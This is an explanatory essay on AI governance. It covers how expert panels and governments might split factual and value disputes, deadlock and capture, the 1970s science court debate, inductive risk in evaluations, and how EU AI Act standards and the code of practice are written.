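# Expert panels for factual disputes and government decisions for policy disputes in AI governance

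## How disputes are split between expert panels and governments

Companies, technical experts, civil society groups and regulators increasingly write rules for artificial intelligence together in multi-stakeholder bodies. Members of these bodies often disagree about what a test showed or how much danger the public should bear. One way to settle such disagreements is to send questions of fact to an expert panel, a group of specialists independent of the parties, and questions of value to a government backstop, a public authority that can impose or approve an outcome when the other parties fail to agree.

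Sending disputes about facts to an expert panel and disputes about values to a government is a form of tiered dispute resolution, in which disputes go to different deciders in a fixed order or according to their type. This particular combination has no agreed name or established literature of its own, though its parts are old and several recent AI proposals contain some of them. Disputes are divided this way because engineers have no special authority over how much risk a society should accept, and ministers are poorly equipped to interpret test logs.

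### One dispute, taken apart

Suppose a developer wants to release a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. An outside evaluator had the model attack a simulated company network fifty times and counted nine complete break-ins. The developer ran what it believed was the same test and counted two. The evaluator had ten days with the model, thinks that was too short, and wants the release held back. The developer answers that ten days was enough and that the model's value to people who defend networks outweighs the danger.

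The expert panel hears the factual question of how often the model breaks in under stated conditions, because evidence could in principle settle it. The panel can compare the two sets of logs, check whether both sides gave the model the same tools and limits, and run the test again. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a scheme for reporting test results in which an independent evaluator re-runs 2% of submissions. Any result outside the reported confidence interval would trigger a factual dispute, which would be resolved on the recorded evidence.

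Conflicting measurements are common. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 100,000 published test results into one public database. Where more than one organisation had reported the same measurement, the scores differed by over 5% of the scale in about half the cases. In some of these cases, no single score is correct. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared repository of evaluation results, corrects clear errors but does not rule on which of two methodologically valid runs is correct. A panel in the invented dispute might likewise find that each count is accurate for its own set-up, and the dispute would then be about which set-up is closer to real use.

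The public authority hears the question of whether nine break-ins in fifty is too many, because it is a normative question, one about what ought to be done. More testing will not answer it, since two people who accept the same figure can still weigh the harm to victims against the benefit to defenders differently.

The dispute over the ten days is harder to assign because it is a mixed question, one whose answer depends on both evidence and a value judgement. The panel can say whether the success rate was still climbing when the time ran out, but not how much uncertainty is tolerable. Someone willing to accept a one-in-ten chance of missing a serious flaw will stop testing much sooner than someone who insists on one in a thousand. Either the panel reports on the evidence and the authority decides whether that is enough, or the authority sets a standard of thoroughness beforehand and the panel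 applies it. "Is the model safe enough to release?" is also a mixed question, which is why the parties can argue for so long without noticing that they are arguing about different things.

A written standard reduces the need for judgement but does not eliminate it. For *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), three analysts checked companies' reports on chemical and biological risks against a detailed list of criteria, and found that deciding whether a report met a criterion still took some subjective judgement. Two analysts usually scored each evaluation separately, then all three met to reconcile the scores. In a small number of cases, they had to vote.

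A disagreement from May 2026 shows how a dispute can be separated into factual and policy questions. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed a report in which the developer Anthropic argued that its models posed very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR found the evidence inadequate. The report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and its summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not do such work in key domains. Anyone with the survey data could settle the factual question of the miscounted answer. The adequacy of the evidence was only partly a factual question, and the two sides could differ on it while agreeing about the level of risk. The policy question of whether a very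 low risk is low enough never came up. It would have come up if METR had judged the risk to be moderate, and METR would have had no authority to answer it.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) contains the published design closest to the whole procedure. An independent verification organisation is a licensed outside body that checks an AI system against set criteria. Under the plan, a company that refuses to hand over information must propose an alternative, and if the two sides still disagree, an arbitration authority makes a final, legally binding decision. A company that disputes a technical finding gets a second opinion from a panel of verification organisations that took no part in the original work. Findings are "evidence, not verdicts", and regulators and courts then decide what they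 mean for the release or use of the system. All four authors belong to a foundation for independent AI evaluation, so they have an interest in the field. They acknowledge that many of the bodies in the plan do not yet exist.

### What the designers have to decide

Designers of a procedure that splits disputes between expert panels and governments still have six choices to make, and those choices account for most of the practical differences between such procedures.

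1. Who makes the sorting decision, that is, who declares a dispute factual, normative or mixed and so determines who hears it? Kalkar and colleagues assign each kind of dispute to a body but name nobody to rule when the parties disagree about the kind. The gap matters because critics have long doubted that anyone can separate facts from values cleanly.
2. Who picks the panel, and who pays it? In the same plan companies pay into a compulsory pooled fund. A separately governed administrator chooses the panel and pays it from a reserve that neither the companies nor the original evaluator can veto. Britain's financial regulator uses a looser model for its "skilled person" reviews: the firm under review pays, and sometimes appoints the reviewer as well.
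3. Do the panel's findings bind anyone? They may bind the authority, bind it unless it gives reasons for departing from them, or merely advise. Kalkar and colleagues give binding force to rulings on access but treat the panel's view of a disputed finding as an opinion, and any issue that remains unresolved stays visible in the record.
4. What deadline applies? A developer that may release its model in the meantime loses nothing by a slow panel. A developer that must wait can lose a great deal.
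5. What is the default outcome, the thing that happens if nobody reaches a decision? The model may go out, stay in, or go out under temporary conditions.
6. Who can appeal, to whom, and on what grounds? An appeal confined to conflicts of interest or procedural error leaves the panel's reading of the evidence alone. An appeal on the merits may simply move the whole argument to a court.

The choices affect one another. Kalkar and colleagues would let an evaluator report "insufficient evidence" as a valid result, so that a company cannot obtain a pass by withholding data. This rule about findings works by changing what happens when the process fails. The default outcome influences negotiations in a similar way.

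### Deadlock and the default outcome

Deadlock is a lasting failure to decide. It arises because some participants can block a decision and prefer the default outcome to any available compromise. For example, a company and a civil society group are negotiating a rule on the release of models, and either can block a decision. Three results are possible, and the numbers represent how much each side values them.

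| Result | Company | Civil society group |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 10 | 0 |
| Compromise | 7 | 6 |
| Strict rule | 2 | 8 |

If the status quo continues when the two sides fail to agree, the company blocks the compromise because it values the status quo at 10 and the compromise at 7. If the strict rule is certain to take effect instead, the company would sign the compromise, but the group blocks it because it values the strict rule at 8 and the compromise at 6. Switching from one certain default to the other therefore changes which side blocks the compromise but doesn't produce an agreement.

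Now suppose that if the company and the group fail to agree, a public authority decides, and it is equally likely to choose either option. Without a deal, the company expects (10 + 2) / 2 = 6 and the group expects (0 + 8) / 2 = 4. The compromise gives the company 7 and the group 6, so both prefer it, and the authority may never have to decide.

Both sides can also accept the compromise when the odds are not 50-50. If the authority imposes the strict rule with probability *p*, failure is worth 10 − 8*p* to the company and 8*p* to the group. The company accepts the compromise if *p* is above 0.375 and the group accepts if *p* is below 0.75, so both accept when *p* is between those figures.

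This assumes that only one compromise is on offer and that both sides know what it is worth to them. It also assumes that the numbers already reflect each side's attitude to risk, so that averaging them makes sense, though a 6 for the group need not equal a 6 for the company. Finally, it assumes that neither side can influence the authority and that both hold the same estimate of *p*. That last assumption is fragile. If the company puts *p* at 0.2 and the group puts it at 0.9, the company values failure at 8.4 and the group values it at 7.2, so both reject the compromise because each is confident of winning.

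The example also assumes that the authority acts at once. Suppose the status quo continues while the authority deliberates, for a share *w* of the period the parties care about. Failure is then worth 10*w* + 6(1 − *w*), or 6 + 4*w*, to the company, which is more than 7 when *w* is more than one quarter. If the authority takes eighteen months to decide on a rule with a useful life of five years, *w* is 0.3, and the company has a reason to block.

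The expert panel is not part of this calculation, but a credible finding from it may change how the two sides value the results if they differ because they believe different things about the model. If they agree on the facts but want different things, a panel report will not resolve the deadlock.

### Defaults in three AI projects

Small technical projects already have such rules, usually with much less at stake. Reuel and colleagues run their database as a volunteer project, and a steering group decides on changes to its format. A substantive proposal stays open for comment for 21 days and passes unless a member of the group files a blocking objection with written reasons and a path to resolution. Disagreements that outlast the comment period go to a simple majority vote. If the vote ties, the group waits 30 days, looks at any new evidence and votes again, and a second tie leaves the status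 quo in place. It therefore takes half the group to stop a change, but that half can do so indefinitely, which puts it in the company's position under the first default above. This is probably harmless for a reporting format. If the same rule governed the release of a dangerous model, the result of a repeated tie would depend on whether "status quo" meant released or unreleased.

*AI Sandbox* (Waseem, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a Finnish project for a shared platform on which companies, universities and public bodies can test AI systems. The team has built a working prototype, but the platform's governance is still a proposal. A steering group drawn from academia, small firms, larger industry and the public sector would meet quarterly and seek consensus, deciding by majority vote if it could not reach one. Disputes over intellectual property and licences would follow a fixed order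 of steps. The steering group may first issue non-binding recommendations to prevent escalation. Mediation is the preferred remedy, and arbitration or the courts, under Finnish law, come last. This sequence does not separate disputes about facts from disputes about values; either kind moves up until it reaches someone who can bind the parties. The paper is also inconsistent about the first step, since another passage has the steering group "arbitrate disputes", which suggests a power to decide them. Parties could therefore disagree about who should hear their dispute.

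In *The Last Vote*, Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025) reject assigning facts and values to separate bodies. They object to "expertocracy", which privileges technical expertise and reduces everyone else to symbolic consultation, and they would match participation to risk. Low-risk uses of AI would call for public comment, and medium-risk uses for citizen panels and workshops. In high-risk cases, stakeholder groups would share formal authority over the decision, with vetoes and access to appeals. Stakeholders' own weightings would also enter the numerical score for a risk's severity, which Sahoo and Chhawacharia defend as making the politics explicit.

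Their default is the opposite of the database project's. If deliberation fails to reconcile the groups, the decision follows the most protective assessment from the communities directly affected. In the payoff example, this comes close to making the strict rule certain, which would leave the civil society group no reason to settle. But an appendix softens the veto considerably. Affected communities would petition for an independent review, a committee would have to reconsider, and the deployer would have to show that it had reduced the risk. Such a petition raises *p* without fixing it at 1, so a compromise might survive. The paper lists as open problems that consensus-building may entrench the status quo and that well-organised, well-resourced actors may dominate the process.

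### Where capture can happen

The second problem is capture, meaning control of a decision by a company, a government or another interest that the procedure should hold in check. The usual definition is narrower. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who defines regulatory capture as the process by which special interests affect state intervention. The paper adds that AI is prone to capture because innovation is fast, resources are concentrated and the industry knows more than its regulators. A procedure that divides decisions between an expert panel and governments can be captured in more places than a single regulator can, and the remedies differ.

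The most familiar kind of capture is capture of the panel. Kalkar and colleagues compare today's market, in which developers choose and pay their own evaluators, with the credit rating agencies before 2008, when a bank that failed to get a top rating from one agency could try another. Pooled funding addresses evaluators' financial dependence on developers but does less about access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who may examine their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe too hard risk losing access. Pooled funding also doesn't address social ties between evaluators and developers' staff. Rules on conflicts of interest vary in strength even among the small projects. Reuel and colleagues require people to declare an interest, whereas Waseem and colleagues would also make steering group members withdraw from the decision.

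Even an honest panel can have its agenda captured if someone else chooses the questions it studies. Kalkar and colleagues argue that this is happening in recent American bills, which concentrate on catastrophic risks from frontier models and so put developers' priorities ahead of more common harms. They cite a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only on an imminent catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. A legislature might choose such a high threshold on its merits, so the threshold alone doesn't prove capture, but it is a warning sign that a company under examination drafted it.

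Outsiders find it harder to notice when an interested party controls whether a dispute goes to an expert panel or to the government. A developer that expects sympathy from engineers can describe the acceptable level of risk as a technical parameter, so that the panel decides it instead of the government. A government that dislikes a finding can declare the matter a policy question. Risk thresholds are an obvious candidate for this kind of relabelling because, as numbers, they look technical. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) recognised that a threshold's legitimacy depends on whether people see the process as independent and open to challenge, as well as on technical soundness.

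Last, an interest may capture the backstop. This can happen without bribery. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that regulators who know less than the firms they oversee find it hard not to defer to them. The interest may also be the government's own, if a ministry wants to use the model. In the payoff example, a company that can push *p* below 0.375 goes back to blocking, even without allies on the expert panel.

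## The science court proposal and whether facts can be separated from values

Giving the factual part of a dispute to experts and the normative part to a government assumes that somebody can tell the two parts apart. American scientists argued over that assumption in the 1970s, when some of them tried to set up an institution that journalists named the science court.

### Kantrowitz's proposal

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed the science court in 1967 for decisions that combine unsettled science with politics or morals and cannot wait until scientists agree. *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010) traces how the plan developed. Kantrowitz distrusted the usual scientific advisory committee because its members often had preconceived ideas and the public could not hold them to account. He wanted to separate out the scientific questions in each decision, have people who had argued for neither side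 judge those questions, and publish the results. In 1975 he added cross-examination and a standing group of distinguished people to serve as judges.

The sociologist Allan Mazur had meanwhile reached much the same idea on his own. In *The Science Court*, Mazur (1993) quotes his 1973 version, which said that scientific judges could decide whether a given dose of radiation might cause a given number of cancers in a population, but had no special wisdom about how many cancers a society should accept in return for its electricity.

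A Ford administration task force, chaired by Kantrowitz and including Mazur, published a more detailed plan, *Science Court Experiment* (1976). Interested groups would apply to argue each side, and the court would choose among them much as agencies choose contractors. The two sides would first list their factual claims. Claims that both accepted would go into the record, and the rest would go to a public hearing, where the advocates could cross-examine each other while a referee kept order. The judges would be established experts from fields next to the disputed one, who could follow the evidence but had not worked on it themselves. Their report would list the agreed facts, rule on the disputed ones where they could, and identify those that nobody could yet decide. Elected officials and their agencies would still decide policy.

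The task force had "no illusions that this procedure will arrive at the truth" (quoted in Field, 2000, *Pursuing Transparency through Science Courts*). It hoped to give urgent decisions a credible technical basis. But the plan gave nobody the power to make a reluctant party attend, which proved very important.

### Minnesota, and some smaller trials

About 250 scientists, lawyers, officials and reporters discussed the plan at Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976. The anthropologist Margaret Mead, its best-known critic there, ended up endorsing an experiment to test it. By January 1977 the leaders of the main American scientific societies had also endorsed one. Then Jimmy Carter replaced Gerald Ford as president, and the national experiment never took place. Mazur attributes this to the new administration's other priorities. Kantrowitz, whom Field quotes, thought that elected officials did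 not want an institution that would limit their freedom to state the facts as they liked.

The science court proposal came closest to a full test in Minnesota, where two utilities were building a high-voltage power line across farmland and opponents said it would harm people's health. In early 1977 the new governor, Rudy Perpich, suggested a science court. A mediator opened talks between the two sides, but they never agreed on a procedure, and the effort had failed by the spring of 1978.

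Other institutions decided the case in the meantime. According to MinnPost's *In the 1970s some Minnesota farmers were very upset about a plan* (2020), the state's environmental council held public hearings, rejected the health claims and allowed construction, and the courts upheld its decision. Environmental Law Reporter's *No Power Line, Inc. v. Minnesota Environmental Quality Council* (1978) dates the state supreme court's ruling to 30 September 1977. Protesters blocked surveyors and damaged equipment, and opponents of the line fired shots that injured a guard. The Minnesota Historical Society's *Power Line Controversy* includes a protest newsletter from December 1977, after the opponents had lost in court, with articles calling for a science court and a halt to construction.

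In every trial Mazur knew of, the side that was losing the policy fight wanted to take part, and the side that was winning had to be prodded. The Minnesota utilities already had the outcome they wanted, and Field notes that defenders of the status quo usually bargain only when they face a possible loss. Banks (1980), in *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect*, concludes from the Minnesota case that a science court suits narrow regulatory disputes among scientists and stops being useful once the public has taken sides. But the case is weak evidence about whether facts can be separated from values, because nobody got as far as trying to separate them.

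Kantrowitz claimed two early successes. He said the threat of a science court had brought together the parties to a dispute over routine breast X-rays for women under 50, after which professional societies changed their recommendation. He also said federal energy officials had used the procedure to compare fusion reactor designs. He later ran hearings at Berkeley and Dartmouth on chemicals that had leaked at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State, and on the "Star Wars" missile defence plan. Mazur describes these hearings as closer to college seminars than to trials, except that nobody could discuss policy.

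Mazur's own trial, at Syracuse University, dealt with the fields around power lines. Two scientists who warned of a hazard gave him a list of factual claims, which he sent to their opponents. The two sides had testified at the same regulatory hearings but had never discussed their disagreements directly. The opponents called the claims vague and untestable, but they generally found a revised list to be a much better statement of what was in dispute. Mazur stopped there, satisfied that he could isolate the factual issues.

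Mazur also concluded that experts who compared their claims point by point disagreed about less than anyone had thought, and that the existing data could not settle any of the few disagreements that remained. The judges would therefore have had little to do except report that nobody knew. He said that if he were designing the science court again, he would leave out the judges and make it a form of mediation.

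The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did try something similar. It convened three scientists to act as judges on the safety of aspartame, an artificial sweetener, and let scientists ask all the questions. Jasanoff (1993), in *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science*, reports that the board was fairly good at locating the scientific disagreements. The board concluded that aspartame needed more testing for brain tumours, but the FDA overrode it and approved some uses without waiting for those tests. Whether to wait was a mixed question, like the invented dispute over ten days of testing.

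### Objections to the split

The physicist Alvin Weinberg had identified part of the difficulty in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972). He argued that people can ask scientific questions that science cannot answer. A few of these are plainly moral. Others look like ordinary empirical questions but would require an impossible experiment. Weinberg calculated that researchers would need about eight billion mice to find out directly whether a very small dose of radiation raises the mutation rate in mice by half a percent. He wanted scientists to state the limits of their science. A panel that follows this advice will sometimes leave a factual question unanswered, and the authority will have to act anyway.

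Barry Casper, a prominent critic of the task force, objected to an earlier step. He thought the choice of which factual questions were significant was usually political. In Minnesota, for instance, a court that heard evidence only on health would have left out the farmers' complaint about their land.

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the role of science in government, goes further and argues that experts can honestly disagree because of their training. A toxicologist and an epidemiologist, for example, may disagree about what makes an experiment adequately controlled. Research scientists usually share enough standards to settle such differences eventually, but regulators work to deadlines, with higher stakes and less settled methods. In an earlier paper on the regulation of carcinogens, she examined how the parties use labels such as "risk assessment" and "peer review" to claim for themselves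 the right to interpret the science.

Her account of American ozone rules gives an example of the tactic. In the late 1970s, scientific advisers to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) criticized a standard it had proposed. The agency replied that some matters, including the meaning of "adverse health effect", were policy and did not need the advisers' review, which led to a lawsuit and more criticism. In the next review, the EPA let its advisers discuss these borderline questions and met with them repeatedly. The advisers eventually supported its disputed method of assessing risk, but the agency had also improved that method in the meantime, so the more cooperative procedure was not the only reason for their support. India and Pakistan have had similar disputes over labels under the Indus Waters Treaty.

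Jasanoff would still keep scientists institutionally separate from policymakers, partly because the public needs to trust that the evidence meets scientific standards. But she rejects the idea that the two groups can do their thinking separately.

Mazur calls the objection a red herring. He grants that values enter all human discussion, but says that for practical purposes only those that make people on opposite sides of a policy report different facts need to be removed. Values that everyone in the dispute shares, he says, do no harm. He had shown, at Syracuse and elsewhere, that opponents could agree on a question such as whether the Love Canal chemicals had made the neighbours ill without agreeing on what to do about it.

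This is a good answer to people who say that nobody can even state a factual question separately from values, but it explains less well how a panel answers one. Mazur's trials left the hardest questions open for lack of data, and those are the questions where a panel has to decide how much evidence is enough.

### The cost of being wrong

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists make value judgments when they accept hypotheses. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to accept it. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, Rudner would require much stronger evidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of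 wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

Cranor (1993), in *Science Courts, Evidentiary Procedures and Mixed Science-Policy Decisions*, applies this reasoning to toxic chemicals. Researchers conventionally treat a result as significant only if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than 5% of the time. Cranor thinks this is roughly as demanding as the criminal law's "beyond a reasonable doubt". The standard suits research, where false alarms waste years of work, but a public health agency usually has more to fear from missing a real hazard. A science court applying it could accurately report that nobody had shown a chemical to cause cancer in humans. If the law leaves chemicals on sale until someone proves harm, that report decides the case for the manufacturer.

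Something like this happened with Alar, a chemical that apple growers used. EPA staff judged it a significant cancer risk and wanted it off the market quickly. The agency's scientific panel found fault with every animal study behind that judgement, so the agency asked the manufacturer for more tests. Jasanoff reports that those tests apparently confirmed the earlier findings. The panel may well have been right about the studies, but its standard of evidence determined whether Alar stayed on the market during the new tests.

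Heather Douglas, another philosopher, extended Rudner's argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She pointed out that scientists make risky choices long before they accept a conclusion. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver from a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, disagreed about how many showed tumours. Classifying borderline slides as tumours makes overregulation more likely, and classifying them as harmless makes underregulation more likely. Douglas argues that scientists can use values to help decide how much evidence is enough, but never as a substitute for evidence or a reason to choose the answer they prefer.

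### Six successes in twenty attempts

An invented case shows how much can depend on this. A model completes an attack in 6 of 20 test runs, and the authority regards a true success rate above 40% as too dangerous. The observed rate is 30%, but with so few runs the true rate could be some way off. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to express that uncertainty, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

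where *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of runs and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 20 this gives (0.396 ± 0.223) / 1.192, or about 15% to 52%. The danger line lies inside the interval. A panel that works to the 95% standard therefore cannot show that the model is above the line, and it cannot show that the model is below it either.

What happens next depends on who has to prove what.

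| Burden of proof | Result of 6 in 20 | How the rule goes wrong over 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator must show a rate above 40% | Release | Releases a model with a true rate of 50% about 87% of the time |
| The developer must show a rate below 40% | Hold back | Holds back a model with a true rate of 30% about 89% of the time |

Both rules use the same test and mathematics, but the public suffers from the panel's ignorance if the regulator has the burden of proof, while the developer and its customers suffer if the developer has it. Further analysis of the 20 runs cannot settle which rule is fairer.

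More runs would narrow the interval. If the model succeeded in 30 of 100, it would be about 22% to 39.6%, just under the 40% threshold. But if the observed rate settled at 38%, the panel would need roughly 2,300 runs to get the whole interval below 40%. Whether that would be worth the delay is also a value judgement.

### Reporting a probability instead

Richard Jeffrey proposed a solution to the problem Rudner raised in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He said scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave other people to act on it. This also avoids the problem that one finding may inform many decisions, each needing a different standard of proof.

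In the invented case, a panel that starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely would report a probability of about 80% that the true rate is below 40%. Releasing the model would then have about a 20% chance of being a mistake, and holding it back about an 80% chance. The authority should therefore hold the model back if it thinks a wrongful release is more than four times as bad as a wrongful delay. The authority weighs the harms itself, so the panel doesn't have to judge them, and nobody has to defend the 95% convention.

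Rudner had anticipated this reply. He would say that reporting a probability of 80% means accepting a hypothesis about the probability, and the panel could be wrong about that too. Suppose an earlier version of the model had succeeded in 5 of 10 runs. If the panel gives those runs equal weight, the probability that the new model is below the line falls to about 62%. An authority that considers a wrongful release three times as bad as a wrongful delay would release the model at 80% but not at 62%. Whether the old runs are relevant is a technical question, but reasonable experts could disagree about the answer.

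Douglas's point about the slides is a more serious problem. Suppose two of the fourteen failed runs stopped one step short of a break-in because time ran out. If the panel counts them as successes, the score becomes 8 in 20, and the 80% probability drops to about 48%. Somebody has to decide how to classify those two runs before Jeffrey's calculation can begin.

A panel could publish every version of the calculation. Cranor doubts that this would help much in practice, since few people outside the field would understand a report stripped of all value judgements. Officials and journalists would then decide for themselves whether the answer was yes or no. Jeffrey's proposal is still useful because it moves the largest value judgement, how to weigh one kind of mistake against the other, from the panel to the authority, though smaller judgements remain in the evidence.

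### Fixing the rule before the test

The authority can also remove many of those value judgements from the panel's work by setting the rules before anyone runs the test. It could announce that the danger line is 40%, that the developer must show a lower rate with 95% confidence, that the test will have 100 runs, and that a run that ends one step short counts as a success. The panel then applies these rules, and officials have made the value judgements in public before either side knows whom they will favour.

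Courts already work this way. Cranor notes that the law deliberately sets different burdens of proof for criminal and civil cases because the mistakes have different consequences. Regulators can do the same. Field says that presumptions, unlike facts, are negotiable, and cites a 1980 judgment in which the US Supreme Court allowed an agency to use cautious assumptions about carcinogens, and so risk overprotection, as long as reputable scientific opinion supported them.

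An authority cannot write such a rule well on its own. With the burden on the developer, a model whose true success rate is 30% would pass a 20-run test about 11% of the time and a 100-run test about 55% of the time. Officials who picked 20 runs to save money might not realise they had nearly banned a model they considered acceptable. They need the experts' help before they make the value judgement, as well as the experts' findings afterwards. This is close to the repeated consultation Jasanoff recommends, and it is compatible with keeping the institutions separate. The US National Research Council's 1983 "Redbook" on risk assessment, which Shrader-Frechette (1995) quotes, warned that an assessment can lose credibility if people see policy considerations affecting it. Publishing the rule at least lets people see which considerations came from the authority.

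When a choice comes up that no rule foresaw, the panel can work out the answer each way and see whether the decision changes. If the authority had fixed the burden of proof but forgotten about the two runs that timed out, the omission would not have mattered. The interval for 8 in 20 is about 22% to 61%, which still contains the danger line, so each burden gives the same decision it gave before. This check applies Mazur's practical point. If the decision does change, the panel should send the choice back to the authority and say what depends on it.

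Much of the separation between facts and values therefore holds for repeatable tests with a known measure of danger, provided that the authority commits to a threshold before the results are in. The separation is much weaker for a new kind of hazard, because nobody knows what to measure until there is some evidence, and by then the people writing the rule can guess whom it will hurt. Even a clear finding does not oblige anyone to accept the threshold. Governments had expert advice on the safety of ractopamine, a livestock drug, but still had to settle its international food standard in a contested vote.

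## AI standards and the code of practice in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, leaves people outside government to write many of the rules that regulators will apply. For high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure, private standards bodies write harmonised standards at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which then approves them. For general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, a group of independent experts wrote a code of practice. The Commission can write its own rules if either effort fails. Nobody formally sorts disputes into factual and normative ones, and both groups of drafters have decided some of each.

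### How a standard gains legal force

Since 1985, legislators have written broad "essential requirements" into EU product safety law, and standards bodies have supplied the detail. The European Commission described the process for AI in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

1. The Commission sends a formal request. It sent the first AI request in 2023 to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, and replaced it with an amended one in 2025.
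2. Experts draft the standards in a joint committee called JTC 21, which the two organisations set up in June 2021. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers. They explain the law and comment on drafts, but they cannot vote and do not write the text.
3. CEN and CENELEC open the draft to public comment, in what they call an enquiry. Their national members then normally hold a formal vote.
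4. The Commission assesses the finished standard against the Act and its own request.
5. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, regulators must presume that a company following the standard complies with the parts of the Act it covers. This is the presumption of conformity.

A company can ignore a standard and show in another way that it complies with the Act. But if it follows the standard, the presumption shifts the burden of proof to the regulator, who must explain any doubts about why following it was not enough. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which draws on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, calls harmonised standards "the cornerstone of efficient EU AI Act compliance". *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate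 lobbying, points out that most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves, which makes the wording of the standards more important.

The Commission says it can check whether a standard matches the law but cannot interfere with its technical content. This roughly assigns technical questions to JTC 21 and legal ones to the Commission, but some questions that look technical are about values. In Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (2026), the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone imagines a government agency that uses AI to screen for fraud when no standard defines an acceptable false-positive rate. A committee that chose 2% or 10% would be deciding how many innocent people should come under suspicion. The Act also requires high-risk systems to be accurate and to allow human oversight. Cofone notes that the best-performing design may be one that people cannot effectively oversee,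 so whoever writes the standard has to decide how much performance to give up for oversight.

The Commission did identify one question of this kind, about what "risk" should mean, which no experiment could have answered. Adopting ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, would have saved JTC 21 some work. But the Commission ruled that the standard could not satisfy the Act's quality management rules, because the two texts had different aims and understood "risk" differently. The Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, whereas international management standards usually define it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives.

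In its final reviews, the Commission plans to use a checklist to confirm that standards agree with EU law, leave no room for arbitrary choices, contain reproducible tests, and set requirements for products rather than for a company's competence or resources. EN 18286, the first standard JTC 21 finished, fits awkwardly with the last criterion. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. The Commission accepted the standard anyway. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, the reference to it appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026.

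After publication, a member state or the European Parliament can file a formal objection if it thinks a standard falls short of the law. The Commission, which approved the standard, then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. Companies and civil society groups can't file objections, but they can comment during the public enquiry or persuade a government to object for them.

### What the Commission can do if standards fail

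The Commission can also replace missing or inadequate standards with "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *Article 41* page gives the conditions in full. The Commission must already have requested a standard, and one of four things must have gone wrong:

- no standards body accepted the request;
- the standards missed their deadline;
- they deal insufficiently with fundamental rights;
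- they do not comply with the request.

The Commission can also use the fallback only if the Official Journal contains no reference to a standard covering the same requirements and the Commission does not expect one "within a reasonable period". A committee that is late but says it has nearly finished can therefore make the fallback hard to use. Nor can the Commission simply overrule a standard it has approved and come to regret, since it would presumably have to withdraw the reference first.

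Before adopting specifications, the Commission must consult an advisory forum of interested groups and submit the draft to a committee of member states, which can block it. A company may depart from the specifications if it can justify its own solution as at least equivalent. The Commission must repeal the specifications once it publishes a reference to a harmonised standard that covers the same requirements. Members of JTC 21 who disliked the Commission's version could therefore replace it by finishing their own standard, if the Commission approved that standard.

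Explanatory notes called recitals precede the Act's articles. According to one recital, as published on the legal documentation site Springlex, if a standard is delayed by its technical complexity, the Commission should take that into account before considering common specifications.

Article 41 also covers general-purpose models, but the Commission could not use it for them in 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, says that the Commission had not yet requested any standards for such models and instead pointed companies to the code of practice.

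### Writing the code of practice

Article 56 of the Act made the AI Office, part of the Commission, responsible for getting a code written by 2 May 2025. The duties of general-purpose model providers would begin on 2 August 2025. If a code could not be finished by then, or if the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could impose common rules.

The AI Office appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. About 1,000 companies, civil society groups, academics and others took part. They divided into four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance inside companies. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and participants commented on each draft in meetings and in writing. Participants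 did not vote, and the chairs decided what went into the next draft. The chairs published the final code on 10 July 2025.

The chairs could settle many disputes by adjusting the text. For example, companies and safety researchers disagreed about when outsiders should test a model. The final code requires independent external evaluation of the riskiest models, but makes exceptions for a model similar to one already shown to be safe and for a company that has searched properly but found no qualified evaluator. Evidence can largely show whether either exception applies, although someone still has to decide how similar the two models must be.

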